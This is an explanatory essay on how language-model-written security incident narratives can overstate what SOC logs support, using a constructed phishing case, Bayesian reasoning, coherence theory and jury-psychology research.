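# How AI-written incident narratives can persuade analysts beyond their evidence

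## How security records become an incident narrative

An incident narrative is a prose account of what happened in a security or system incident, in what order and why. A company that finds an intruder on its network needs one before it can decide which machines to isolate and whom to notify. Many analysts still write these accounts by hand after reading evidence from many separate tools, but language models have begun to take over the writing. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 security practitioners, who ranked report writing among the most useful and most feasible jobs for a language model. One engineer's team was testing model-written report text at the time of the interview and later put it into production.

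Security records are long and tedious to read, and a model can turn them into a page of clear prose in a minute or two. But unsupported sentences can read as well as supported ones, so a reader cannot tell from the prose alone how much to believe. The problem starts well before the writing, with what the security tools record and what happens to those records before they reach the model.

Most of this work is done by a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Some organisations run their own SOC and others hire one. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes the SOC as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert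 Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe the usual division of labour: Tier 1 analysts sort incoming alerts, Tier 2 analysts investigate the ones that look serious, and Tier 3 analysts do forensics and search for attackers who haven't triggered an alert.

Security operations centers (SOCs) receive far more alerts than their analysts can investigate. SOCs never investigate 55% of their alerts, according to Dropzone AI, a vendor of AI tools for SOCs. In one large operation that Ndichu and colleagues cite, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were connected to a true attack. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a Dropzone AI survey in which 39% of respondents used AI in full production.

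### What the tools record

A record is one item of evidence from one tool, such as a log entry, an alert or a ticket note. Each tool captures only a narrow range of events. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, guidance from several governments' cyber security agencies, lists in detail what organisations should keep from each tool.

The email gateway screens incoming mail and logs each message's sender, recipients, subject line, attachment names and the reputation of the sending address. These fields don't show whether the recipient opened the message or typed a password into a linked page.

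The sign-in service checks passwords and gives other systems proof of a user's identity. Its records tie an account to a time and a network address. Anyone who signs in with the password produces the same record as the account's owner.

An endpoint monitor on each laptop and server logs the programs that start, the files that change and the connections the machine opens. PowerShell, the command language built into Windows, appears constantly in these logs, and both administrators and attackers use it. Logging guidance treats the start of a process, the command line behind it and the text of the script as separate things to log, so an organisation can easily know that PowerShell ran without knowing what it did.

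The firewall sits at the edge of the network and logs the traffic it blocks or lets through, typically with addresses and volumes. The log can show that a machine sent out a certain number of megabytes, but usually not what they contained, because most traffic is encrypted.

Records from all of these flow into a central log search system called a SIEM (security information and event management), which analysts query much as they would a search engine. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), requires US federal agencies to retrieve and centralise logs from multiple sources so that they can map patterns of attack.

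### From raw records to prose

Cadet, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, built a system that turns raw logs into a written report, and they traced each of its misses to the stage where it arose. They ran it with eight language models on 17 malware exercises with published solutions, and on one staged attack against a Windows network. Much stronger models have come out since, but that matters less because two of the three kinds of failure they found arose in the parts of the system around the model and affected every model alike.

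Reliability engineers, who keep online services running, use similar pipelines to diagnose outages. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of language models for log analysis, describes engineers using log summaries to write incident reports and to hand a problem to the next person on call. It also describes models used to search for a failure's root cause.

*Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* describes two stages of collection. Devices write their logs and send them to a central point, and the SIEM then takes in a selection. The agencies strongly discourage putting every log into the SIEM, so its searches leave out some records by design. Records can also go missing by accident. In an August 2026 document covered by Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA, the US civilian cyber security agency, warned that a fully connected source can still be useless if its data comes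 late, lacks key details or carries unreliable timestamps. The system that Cadet and colleagues built read network traffic and Windows event logs but had no email gateway logs, so it could not observe the delivery of a phishing email, however good the model.

Even a modest collection of logs is too large for a model to read whole. In one exercise with 3,694 log events, Cadet and colleagues skipped the preparation and gave each model as many raw logs as would fit. The most any model could fit was 158. These were the earliest events, mostly a computer's harmless start-up activity, and every model missed the attacker's servers. The logs are therefore filtered first, using a library of ready-made searches that pulls out suspicious activity and condenses thousands of events into ranked counts.

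Filters can remove important evidence without the analyst noticing. One search kept only the ten most frequent results in each field, which dropped an eleventh command-and-control server (a machine from which an attacker directs infected computers). In one exercise, a common filter that removes routine traffic to Google's services would have hidden the entire route of infection, because the attackers had put their installer on Google's Firebase storage. Cadet and colleagues fixed the filter, but they had a published solution to compare against, which a SOC doesn't have during a real incident.

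Retrieval narrows the material again. The system converts each question, such as "which machine is infected?", and each block of search results into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then gives the model only the closest matches, seven by default, so a relevant block that ranks eighth is left out. In one exercise, moving from three blocks to seven raised the best model's recall, the share of the known answers that it found, from 50% to 100%. In the largest exercise, tripling the limit on prompt length raised recall from 27% to 98%. But most models did no better with fourteen blocks than with seven, and several did slightly worse.

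The next step is to decide which records belong to the same story. Ndichu and colleagues describe a typical attack as a chain that runs from a phishing email through stolen credentials to data leaving the network. Each alert appears in a different tool and looks unremarkable there. Software groups such alerts by meaning and timing into what the researchers call "incident hypotheses". "Hypotheses" is an apt word, but people tend to drop it when they write the story down.

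In a worked example from Cadet and colleagues, intrusion alerts listed an internal address but no user. Sign-in logs linked that address to an employee's account and a workstation, and web logs showed a PowerShell file arriving there from a hostile server. The model linked the three sets of records through the shared address and concluded that the user had downloaded the file. It identified the right machine and account, but a shared address isn't enough to determine whether the person or a program already on the machine started the download. Grouping can also go wrong when harmless activity stands out more than the attack. In another exercise, three computers shared a network and only one had a confirmed infection. The healthy computers' bursts of sign-in traffic were larger than the infected one's low-volume traffic to its controller.

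The model then writes the narrative. Cadet and colleagues instructed their model to give specific evidence, name the blocks it had relied on, and answer "Not found in provided data" where the evidence fell short. At its best, this step can connect records in a way that the earlier steps cannot. In the staged Windows attack, one record showed a request for a digital certificate in the administrator's name, and another showed the system issuing that certificate to an ordinary user. Each operation is routine on its own, but the model spotted the mismatch, connected it to later sign-ins as the administrator, and correctly described an impersonation.

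Summarising records as prose also loses detail. When Cadet and colleagues asked for a list of timestamped steps instead of a narrative, the two best models found more of the known attack steps, reaching 96%. One of those models fell to 62% when it was given the full fifteen minutes of the attack at once instead of in five-minute windows, partly because the data was too large to fit and partly because the model summarised steps it should have listed. Long investigations add further rounds of summarising. The analysis agent in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) splits long findings into segments, summarises the first, and carries that summary forward into the next, so a detail dropped early is unlikely to reappear. *DeepFaith* (2026) cites work by Kramer and colleagues in which fully autonomous incident summaries often left out key details and introduced factual errors.

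In the staged attack, every step that the models reported was real malicious activity. But all of the test cases contained an attack, so they cannot show what the system would write about innocent records that resemble one, and SOCs see plenty of those. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that a language model kept flagging the nightly backups, because large encrypted transfers at night fit the pattern of data theft and nothing in the model's input described the backup schedule.

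Last, an analyst decides whether to close the case, escalate it or act at once, such as by locking an account. The practitioners disagreed about how much of this to automate. One thought that wrongly locking an account did little harm, since an administrator can unlock it the next day, while another considered automatic action too risky. At one company with more than 150,000 employees, a language model already helps sort "impossible traveller" alerts, which fire when one account signs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. An analyst who works from the narrative alone can miss what happened earlier in the process, including failed searches and sources that nobody queried. CISA's answer, according to Help Net Security, is to treat AI output as derived data and keep it linked to the original records, so that a reviewer can challenge the result.

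### A constructed incident

Real cases run to thousands of records. The following one is constructed, with no real company or employee behind it, and is small enough to check by hand. A SOC holds six records from one morning:

1. Email gateway, 09:02: delivery of a suspicious email to an employee.
2. Sign-in service, 09:40: a sign-in to her account from an unfamiliar address.
3. Endpoint monitor, 10:05: a PowerShell process on her laptop.
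4. Firewall, 10:12: 40 MB sent from the laptop to an outside host.
5. SIEM: a search for activity on the file server, which returned nothing because the server's logs had stopped arriving.
6. Travel system: a booking that places her at a hotel whose network owns the unfamiliar address.

A language model receives all six and writes:

> A phishing email that arrived at 09:02 stole the employee's password. At 09:40 the attacker signed in to her account from an unfamiliar address, and at 10:05 ran PowerShell on her laptop. At 10:12 the attacker sent 40 MB of company data to an outside host. The file server was untouched.

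The paragraph is good, and every time and number in it is correct. To check it, an analyst has to break it into atomic claims, the smallest statements they can check separately. Four of these claims restate records, but no record supports the other four.

| Recorded facts | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|
| A suspicious email arrived at 09:02. | The email stole her password. |
| Someone signed in to her account from an unfamiliar address at 09:40. | An attacker signed in and ran PowerShell. |
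| PowerShell ran on her laptop at 10:05. | The 40 MB was stolen company data. |
| The laptop sent 40 MB to an outside host at 10:12. | The file server was untouched. |

(Strictly, the claim about the attacker is two atomic claims, one for each act.)

Much of the story's force comes from its links, which are claims that join records by time, cause or a shared actor. The claim that the sign-in came after the email is a link by time, and the timestamps support it as long as the two tools' clocks agree. The claim that the email yielded the password is a link by cause, but the gateway logged only a delivery, and no record shows the employee opening the message or entering a password anywhere. The phrase "the attacker" is a link by shared actor, and it joins records from three tools, none of which identifies a person. The firewall logged only a volume and a destination, and a backup to an outside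 provider could have left the same entry.

The file server is a gap, meaning a part of the incident where records are missing or nobody searched. A search comes back empty both when nothing happened on the server and when its logs never arrived. Here the logs had stopped, so the empty result is not evidence that the server was untouched.

The narrative leaves out the hotel booking, which creates a conflict. A conflict occurs when two records, or a record and a claim, cannot both be right or point to rival explanations. If the employee was staying at the hotel, she may have signed in from her room. Someone else on the hotel's network could also have had her password, so the booking does not show that the sign-in was legitimate, but it gives the analyst a reason to call her before locking the account.

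## What it means for records to support a narrative

Support is the degree to which the records make a claim probable. To estimate it, an analyst needs to know how probable the claim was before the record came in, and how much more often such a record turns up when the claim is true than when it is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, combines the two:

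odds after the record = odds before × (chance of the record if the claim is true ÷ chance of the record if it is false)

Suppose an alert fires in six of every seven attacks and in one of every seven harmless cases. It is six times as common in attacks as in harmless cases, so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 6. If one case in ten is an attack, the odds start at 1 to 9. The alert raises them to 6 to 9, which is a probability of 40%.

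That alert is useful, but the case is still more likely to be harmless than not. The philosopher C. I. Lewis, whose 1946 book started much of the modern work on coherence, used "support" to mean only the rise in probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, one proposition supports another in Lewis's sense if assuming the first makes the second more probable. An analyst also has to consider how probable an attack is overall, because the decision to lock an account depends on that probability, not on how much the last alert changed it.

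Excess confidence is an analyst's confidence in a narrative minus the confidence its records warrant. The records for this alert warrant 40% confidence in an attack, so an analyst who is 90% sure after reading a fluent paragraph about it has an excess of 50 percentage points. The excess can also be negative. An analyst worn down by false alarms might be only 10% sure, which is 30 points too low.

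Measuring this is hard mainly because it requires knowing the probability that the records warrant. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) simulated cases with known probabilities so that they could compute the exact answer and compare it with the probability a language model gave. Real incidents don't come with such an answer, but a team with a batch of closed cases can compare its analysts' average confidence with the share of claims that turned out to be true. It can also show the same cases in two formats and score the stated probabilities by their squared distance from the outcomes. Shao and colleagues point out that the difference between the two formats' scores estimates which one brings people closer to the warranted probability, even if nobody can calculate it. The team needs both measures because the squared score doesn't show whether people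 believed too much or too little.

### False, unsupported and uncertain claims

An unsupported claim may still be true. If the model in the constructed incident had written that the laptop sent 400 MB, the claim would almost certainly be false, because the firewall recorded 40 MB. "The file server was untouched" may well be true, but the server's logs are missing and no other record makes the claim more probable. "The email stole her password" is nearly as poorly supported. The sign-in at 09:40 makes theft a little more probable, but the hotel booking cancels most of that increase.

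Other claims are supported but uncertain. An email from a sender with a bad reputation, with an attachment that has a double file extension, is probably malicious, though gateways do misjudge ordinary mail. The narrative should include "probably" when it makes such a claim. Even a well-supported claim can be false. If the laptop's clock ran an hour fast, a record could support "PowerShell ran at 10:05" when it actually ran at 9:05.

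*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace evidence through AI agents, warns that a cited source can be relevant to a claim without supporting it. A narrative that cited the gateway record as evidence that the password was stolen would have this fault but still look well sourced. The survey also distinguishes unsupported claims from omitted evidence. In the constructed incident, the omitted evidence is the hotel booking. Checking every sentence against its source would not reveal the booking, because no sentence mentions it.

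### Added detail makes a story less probable

Suppose, generously, that each of the incident's four unsupported claims has a probability of 0.8, given that the ones before it are true. The probability that all four are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.41. The probabilities are conditional because the truth of one claim can make another more likely. If an attacker did run PowerShell on the laptop, the 40 MB is more likely to be stolen data, and the 0.8 already accounts for this. If the claim about the attacker is split into its two acts, each with a probability of 0.8, the total falls to 0.33. The paragraph as a whole can therefore be more likely than not to contain an error even when each sentence is probably true.

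This is the conjunction rule. On the same evidence, adding a claim to a story can never make the story more probable. People often judge the longer story more probable, partly because the added claim may be what connects the others. The philosophers Peter Klein and Ted Warfield used this rule in 1994 to argue that coherence does not lead to truth. In a simple version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one source reports that Tweety is a bird and another that Tweety cannot fly, which fit together badly. Adding that Tweety is a penguin makes the set much more coherent, but all three claims are less likely to be true together than the first two. In the incident, the claim "The email stole her password" similarly explains why an odd email and an odd sign-in came on the same morning, but it could be wrong, so including it makes the whole account less likely to be true.

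A good reply to Klein and Warfield is that the added claim in the example comes with new evidence, a third source's report that Tweety is a penguin. Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson showed in 2002 that a longer story, judged with its extra report, can be more probable than the shorter story was without it. In an incident narrative, if a web log turns up showing that the employee's laptop submitted a form to the phishing page, the story gains a claim and becomes more probable. If the model adds the stolen password with no new record, only the conjunction rule applies, so the added claim cannot make the story more probable.

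### When two alerts count as one

Suppose a second alert fires, which by itself would also multiply the odds by 6. If the two alerts are independent, together they raise the odds from 1:9 to 36:9, a probability of 80%. But if the second alert looks for the same thing in the same log, it was bound to fire once the first one did, so the probability stays at 40%. An analyst who doesn't know about the shared log and treats the two tools' alerts as independent overestimates the probability by 40 percentage points.

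In this calculation, two alerts are independent if, among real attacks, whether one fired doesn't change the probability that the other did, and the same holds among harmless cases. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a paper on AI agents with long-term memory, calls it "false corroboration" when several items from one source pass for a consensus. It proposes tracing each item back to its original sources and treating two items as independent only if they have no source in common. That test would catch the shared log but miss a nightly backup that sets off both the firewall and the endpoint monitor, because the two tools keep separate logs even though their false alerts have the same cause.

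Most real cases fall between full independence and plain copying. If the two alerts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, both fire in 39 of every 49 attacks and in 4 of every 49 harmless cases. Together they multiply the odds of an attack by 9.75, which gives a probability of 52%, much closer to the result for one alert than for two independent ones. Shao and colleagues take a formula from earlier work for sources with normally distributed errors, in which *k* sources with correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, three sources are equivalent to one and a half independent ones, and no number of sources is equivalent to more than two.

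Strong language models can accurately combine dependent reports when the prompt states how dependent they are. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources, along with the exact degree of dependence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the right probability in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three fully dependent reports as about 2.9 independent ones, when they should have counted as one. In a SOC, though, nobody knows exactly how dependent the reports are. When the researchers withheld the figures and described the dependence only in words, Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since the exact answer used figures that the models no longer had.

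A blanket rule to count each source once is not a reliable fix either. It helped Haiku when the reports were fully dependent, but it made Opus and Sol perform worse when reports with the same source label erred independently, because they discarded good evidence.

A second model's agreement with the narrative is weaker evidence than it seems. Shao and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues in which larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even across providers. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) studied twelve models and found that a model more readily accepts a wrong answer from outside if it was already inclined to make that mistake.

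### The argument from agreement

Coherence is how well the parts of a story fit together, whether or not they are true. The argument that a coherent set of reports is probably true goes like this:

1. The reports are independent of each other.
2. Each source is somewhat reliable, so that its report alone makes what it reports more probable.
3. Therefore, agreement among the reports makes what they agree on more probable still.

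Lewis's example was a group of "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Suppose there are 100 suspects, all equally likely to be guilty, and each witness names the right one only 30% of the time and otherwise picks at random among the rest. If one witness names a suspect, the probability that the suspect is guilty is 30%. If a second witness names the same person, it rises to about 95%, because two mistaken witnesses would rarely pick the same person.

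Agreement between security alerts is weaker evidence than agreement between Lewis's witnesses. An alert either fires or doesn't, so two mistaken alerts can easily coincide. Two tools that separately identify the same obscure address are closer to Lewis's case.

An AI-written narrative most obviously breaks the premise of independence. Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, notes that coherence makes no difference to the probability of truth if the reporters have "fudged their story into agreement". One model writes every sentence of a narrative with the same records in its prompt, and each sentence follows on from the last, so how well the sentences fit together mostly reflects how the model writes. *Against Coherence*, Huemer's (2006) review of Olsson's book of the same name, makes a similar point, that a single witness cannot make an improbable story much more coherent by repeating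 it. Only the underlying records can count as separate witnesses, and only if they are independent of each other.

Two pieces of evidence that each support a claim can together count against it if they are not independent. For example, a large transfer from one server at 2 a.m. looks like theft, and so does a large transfer from another server. But if both transfers start at the same second every night, they look like scheduled backups.

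Philosophers long disputed the second premise. Lewis held that each witness must have some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour, a later defender of coherence, replied that independent agreement was enough without it. The odds formula shows why Lewis was right on the usual definitions. A worthless report is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it multiplies the odds by 1. The factors for independent reports are multiplied together, so any number of worthless reports leaves the odds unchanged. For example, a detection rule that fires as often on administrators as on intruders is worthless in this sense, and agreement among ten such independent rules would not make an intrusion any more likely.

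Michael Huemer, who gave an early version of this proof, later argued that the usual definition of independence is too strict. Under a looser definition, two reports can together support a claim that neither supports alone. But he showed only that this is possible, and he concedes in his review that it is no clearer how anyone could justify the looser assumption than the original two.

The conclusion does follow from the two premises together, but it establishes only that the probability rises, not how high it ends up. Two independent alerts that each multiply the odds by 6 raise a probability of one in ten to 80%, but they raise a probability of one in a thousand to only 3.5%.

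### Why no coherence score tracks truth in general

Two proofs from the 2000s show that there is no general measure of coherence by which a more coherent set of reports is always more likely to be true, even when the sources are independent and partly reliable. An analyst therefore can't simply score rival narratives for coherence and trust the one that scores highest.

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, prove that four harmless-looking assumptions about coherence cannot all be true. The assumptions are that coherence belongs to whole sets of claims, that any two sets can be ranked by it, that it depends only on the probabilities of the claims and their combinations, and that, other things being equal, the more coherent set is the more probable one once the reports are in. The proof uses two sets of three claims. For each set, the table gives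 the probability, before any report arrives, that a given number of the claims are false, and the probability that all three are true once a source has reported each.

| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true, strong sources | All true, weak sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 61% | 17% |
| Set B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 65% | 15% |

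A strong source is ten times as likely to make its report if the claim is true as if it is false, and a weak source twice as likely. Strong sources are seldom wrong about more than one claim, so if the full story is false, most likely exactly one claim is false. That is less likely in set B, so strong sources support set B's story more. Weak sources are often wrong about two claims, and set B has most of its probability on exactly two being false, so weak sources support set A's story more. The sets tie when each report multiplies the odds by 5. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, its ranking is wrong for sources either stronger or weaker than that. If the sets start out equally probable, this contradiction disappears with two claims per set but returns with three, and incident narratives usually have far more than three.

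Olsson proved a similar result for the simplest case there is, two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. Each witness either always tells the truth or merely guesses, and nobody knows which. If the story starts with probability *h* and each witness has a chance *r* of being a truth-teller, then after both reports its probability is

(*h* + *r*(1 − *h*))² ÷ (*h* + *r*²(1 − *h*))

When *r* is 0.5, a story that started at 10% ends at 93%, and one that started at 30% ends at 89%. The less likely story ends higher because two guessers would seldom have agreed on it. When *r* is 0.1, the order reverses, and the stories end at 33% and 45%. A measure that depends only on the content of the stories must rank the two pairs of reports the same way at both values of *r*, so it ranks them wrongly at one of them. The only way to avoid this is to give all cases of full agreement the same score, but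 then the measure can't distinguish between them.

Critics have attacked several of the assumptions. Bovens and Hartmann doubt that any two sets can be ranked, and in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* they look for a measure that need not rank them all. Olsson answers that a measure could call the two problem sets equally coherent. Huemer objects to what Olsson holds equal. If each claim's own starting probability stays fixed, then Tomoji Shogenji's measure, which divides the probability that all the claims are true together by the product of their separate probabilities, does track truth. The objection is fair in philosophy but helps little in a SOC, where rival narratives contain different claims with different starting probabilities. Olsson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a defender who holds more and more things equal may end up making the thesis true by definition.

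A more practical defence is that coherence can indicate probability without being an infallible guide. Angere (2007) argues for this in *The defeasible nature of coherentist justification*. In his simulations, for almost all the established measures, the more coherent set was also the more probable one in most cases. Olsson and Schubert (2007), in *Reliability conducive measures of coherence*, found that on some measures greater coherence makes it more probable that the sources are reliable, at least in a standard case, though Schubert later proved that no measure does this in general. *Why Coherence Matters* (Hartmann and Trpin, 2023) proposes a newer measure. All of this work concerns reports from separate sources, so it gives no reason to trust a narrative because its sentences fit together.

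### What coherence can show in an investigation

The philosopher Lydia McGrew suggests asking whether the evidence, taken together, raises the probability of a particular hypothesis and whether each item contributes to that, rather than how well the claims fit each other. If both conditions hold, the evidence confirms the hypothesis. This approach suits incident work well. An analyst can list the records behind a story, check that they don't share a log or an innocent cause, and ask how much more often each one would turn up if the story were true than if it were false.

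The records in the constructed incident only weakly support the hypothesis that someone other than the employee used her account. The hotel booking weakens the sign-in as evidence, and the PowerShell process and the transfer both have common innocent explanations. All of these records are consistent with that hypothesis, but also with an ordinary day of work while traveling.

The analyst can still use the story to decide what to check. If an attacker stole data with PowerShell, the script should contain commands that collect files and send them out, and the company should have no business reason to contact the outside host. The employee can say whether she signed in at 09:40. These checks are more useful than rereading the narrative because their results depend on whether the story is true. If the script belongs to the company's backup software, the claim of data theft fails, and the claim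 that the password was stolen becomes much less plausible.

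## Why coherent stories are convincing

People seldom weigh a large body of evidence item by item, as the odds formula requires. In the 1980s the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie studied how jurors reach verdicts. They concluded that jurors build a story from the evidence and then judge the story, so the evidence affects the verdict mainly through the story (summarised in their chapter of Klein's *Decision Making in Action*, 1993). Trial evidence, like security records, is bulky and arrives out of order. In both, nobody observed some of the critical events, and one item often means little until another turns up.

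### The story model

In Pennington and Hastie's story model, a juror first builds a story that explains the testimony, drawing on knowledge of similar events and of how stories usually go. A complete story has a triggering event, a person with a goal, actions and consequences, and jurors infer parts that the witnesses didn't supply. The juror then learns the possible verdicts from the judge and looks for the one that best fits the story. For example, a juror may have to decide whether "pinned against a wall" amounts to "unable to escape" in a plea of self-defence.

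Pennington and Hastie (1986), in *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, tested the story model on people from jury pools. Those who chose different verdicts had built different stories from the same evidence, but they had much the same understanding of what the verdicts meant. Pennington and Hastie therefore expect most bias and disagreement to arise while people are constructing the story. An analyst who receives a finished narrative skips that stage because the language model has already constructed the story.

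How sure a juror feels about a story depends on how much of the evidence it covers, how coherent it is, and whether any other story would do as well. In Hastie and Pennington's *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, coherence includes completeness, consistency and plausibility, and jurors judge plausibility mostly by comparing the story with events they already know.

The phishing narrative from the constructed incident does well on all of these. It runs from a cause to a consequence, it doesn't contradict itself, and every analyst has seen cases like it. It also seems to cover the evidence, because it leaves out the hotel booking, the one record it can't easily explain. The reader has no second story to compare it with. The narrative would have all these strengths even if nobody had stolen the password. Hastie and Pennington warn that jurors give too little weight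 to the credibility of sources and to the strength of the reasoning from evidence to conclusion, which is the weakest part of the phishing narrative.

Stories also affect memory. OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011) describes an experiment in which people read 119 statements from a real murder trial, gave a verdict, and then took a surprise memory test. Those who voted guilty remembered more of the statements that belonged to the prosecution's story, and also claimed to remember more statements that followed from that story but had never been in the evidence. People who voted not guilty did the same with the defence's story. An analyst could similarly remember seeing a record of the stolen password when only the AI-written narrative mentioned it.

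### The same evidence in a different order

The memory test can't show whether stories cause verdicts, since people might choose a verdict and then make up a story to justify it. Pennington and Hastie therefore ran an experiment that kept the evidence the same and varied how easy it was to piece together each side's story. Mock jurors listened to a taped summary of a murder trial, with 50 statements for the prosecution followed by 50 for the defence, and chose between murder and not guilty. The jurors were 130 paid students, according to Get Revising's *Pennington and Hastie order of testimony*, a set of exam-revision cards. Each side's statements were either in story order, which matched the order of events, or in witness order, which matched the order of testimony at the original trial. The table gives the share of jurors who voted to convict.

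| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Changing only the order of the evidence changed the conviction rate by as much as 47 percentage points. When both sides used the same order, the choice of order made little difference. The large differences came when one side's case was easier to follow than the other's. Jurors' ratings of one side's case also depended on how the other side had ordered its evidence. According to OnFiction, people were most confident in their verdicts when they heard the evidence in story order.

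An AI-written incident narrative is most like the 78% condition. It presents one explanation in story order and leaves the evidence for any other explanation scattered among the records. The students heard all 100 statements, but an analyst who reads only the narrative may never see the records that support another explanation.

Adding a rival explanation doesn't necessarily make a story less convincing. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) cites work by McKenzie, Lee and Chen in which mock jurors convicted more often after a weak defence story than after none. An incident narrative that mentions a possible legitimate sign-in and dismisses it in half a sentence could likewise make an analyst more certain of an attack.

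In their chapter for Klein, Pennington and Hastie expect people to skip building a story when they recognise a familiar pattern at once, as doctors often do with routine cases. Tier 1 analysts who sort hundreds of similar alerts probably work more like this, so the story model is a better guide to the longer investigations that follow.

### Why extra detail is persuasive

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people readily break the conjunction rule by judging a more detailed story to be more probable. Their best-known problem describes Linda, a woman who majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. It then offers two statements, that Linda is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. According to Futility Closet's *The Linda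 Problem* (2011), 85% of respondents in their study called the second statement more probable, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how closely each statement resembles the description and use that in place of probability.

Critics reply that many respondents may have reasoned well about a different question. The words "bank teller" can sound like "bank teller who isn't a feminist" when they appear next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", and the longer statement could then easily be more probable. "Probable" can also mean "plausible" in everyday speech. People make the error much less often when they are asked for counts, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman reported this effect themselves and thought that counts help people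 see that one group contains the other, while their critics think that counts simply leave less room for misreading.

The objection about "bank teller" doesn't apply to another of their experiments. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the first group can't have taken its question to mean "suspension but no invasion", since it never saw the other statement.

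An analyst who reads a single narrative is in a similar position to those forecasters. The invasion gave them a reason for the break in relations, just as the stolen password gives the analyst a reason for the odd sign-in. The analyst never sees a shorter account with only the sign-in and the transfer, which might have prompted them to ask what evidence there is that the password was stolen.

### Hearing only one side

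An analyst who knows that an account is one-sided could in principle allow for it. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether people do this. In their first experiment, students read about six legal disputes and predicted how many of 20 jurors, who had read both sides' arguments, had sided with the plaintiff. Some students read only one side's arguments, and the researchers reminded them of this for every case. The arguments added no facts to the neutral background that everyone read, and the other side's reply was fairly easy to guess.

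Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff. The average was 9.5 among those who read only the defendant's arguments and 11.3 among those who read both sides. In another experiment, actors played the lawyers on video, and the difference between the two one-sided groups grew from about three votes to five.

The students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. Those who had read one side gave slightly narrower ranges than those who had read both, 10.4 votes wide on average against 11.1. They should have given wider ones, since someone who has seen only half the arguments has more to be unsure about. The difference was about the same on video, at 7.9 against 8.6. The effect is small, but the extra confidence was not justified, because students who read only the defendant's arguments were about as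 accurate as those who read both sides, and students who read only the plaintiff's were less accurate.

Brenner and colleagues attribute the narrower ranges to coherence, because arguments from one side agree with each other while arguments from both sides conflict. Most people seem to recognize that one-sided evidence should make them less confident. When the researchers asked one group directly, 60% said they would be more confident if they had seen both sides.

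In the last experiment, a simple question removed much of the bias in the predictions. Half the students first rated whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read, which cut the gap between the one-sided predictions from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, these students expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker, so the students who weren't asked had probably not thought about the other side, rather than considered it and judged it weak.

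### When the conclusion changes the evidence

People also revise their reading of the evidence to fit the conclusion they are moving towards. The legal scholar Dan Simon and the psychologist Keith Holyoak showed this in 1999 with a made-up libel case, in which a software company sued a man over a message he posted on an online bulletin board. Before seeing the case, participants rated some of its disputed points separately, such as whether a bulletin board is more like a newspaper or a telephone network. When they rated the points again after reaching a verdict, their answers had shifted to match it. Those who sided with the company now thought the board was more like a newspaper, which is responsible for what it prints, while those who sided with the defendant thought it was more like a telephone network.

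Simon and Holyoak use the term "coherence shift" for the way people's view of the evidence changes to fit the conclusion they are reaching. In their account, the evidence favours a conclusion, which in turn makes ambiguous evidence look more favourable, and this continues until most of the evidence fits. In later experiments, Simon, Holyoak and colleagues found that the shift starts before people commit to a verdict, so it can't just be a way to justify a decision they have already made.

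Some of this is sound reasoning. If an attacker controls a laptop, an unexplained transfer from it is more likely to be theft. The mistake is to then count the transfer as further evidence of an attacker. In the earlier example, an alert raised the probability of an attack from 10% to 40%. If the firewall also logged a transfer of a kind that is equally common in attacks and in harmless cases, the probability should stay at 40%. But an analyst who already suspects an attack may treat such a transfer as twice as common in attacks. That takes the odds from 6:9 to 12:9 and the probability to 57%, with the extra 17 percentage points coming entirely from the analyst's suspicion.

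Temple Law's *Brain Lessons* describes a mock trial in which people who first saw only evidence of guilt leaned strongly towards conviction at the halfway point, but the effect did not last once they had all the facts. An analyst persuaded by a narrative may also change their mind after reading the records, but won't have that chance if they close the case first.

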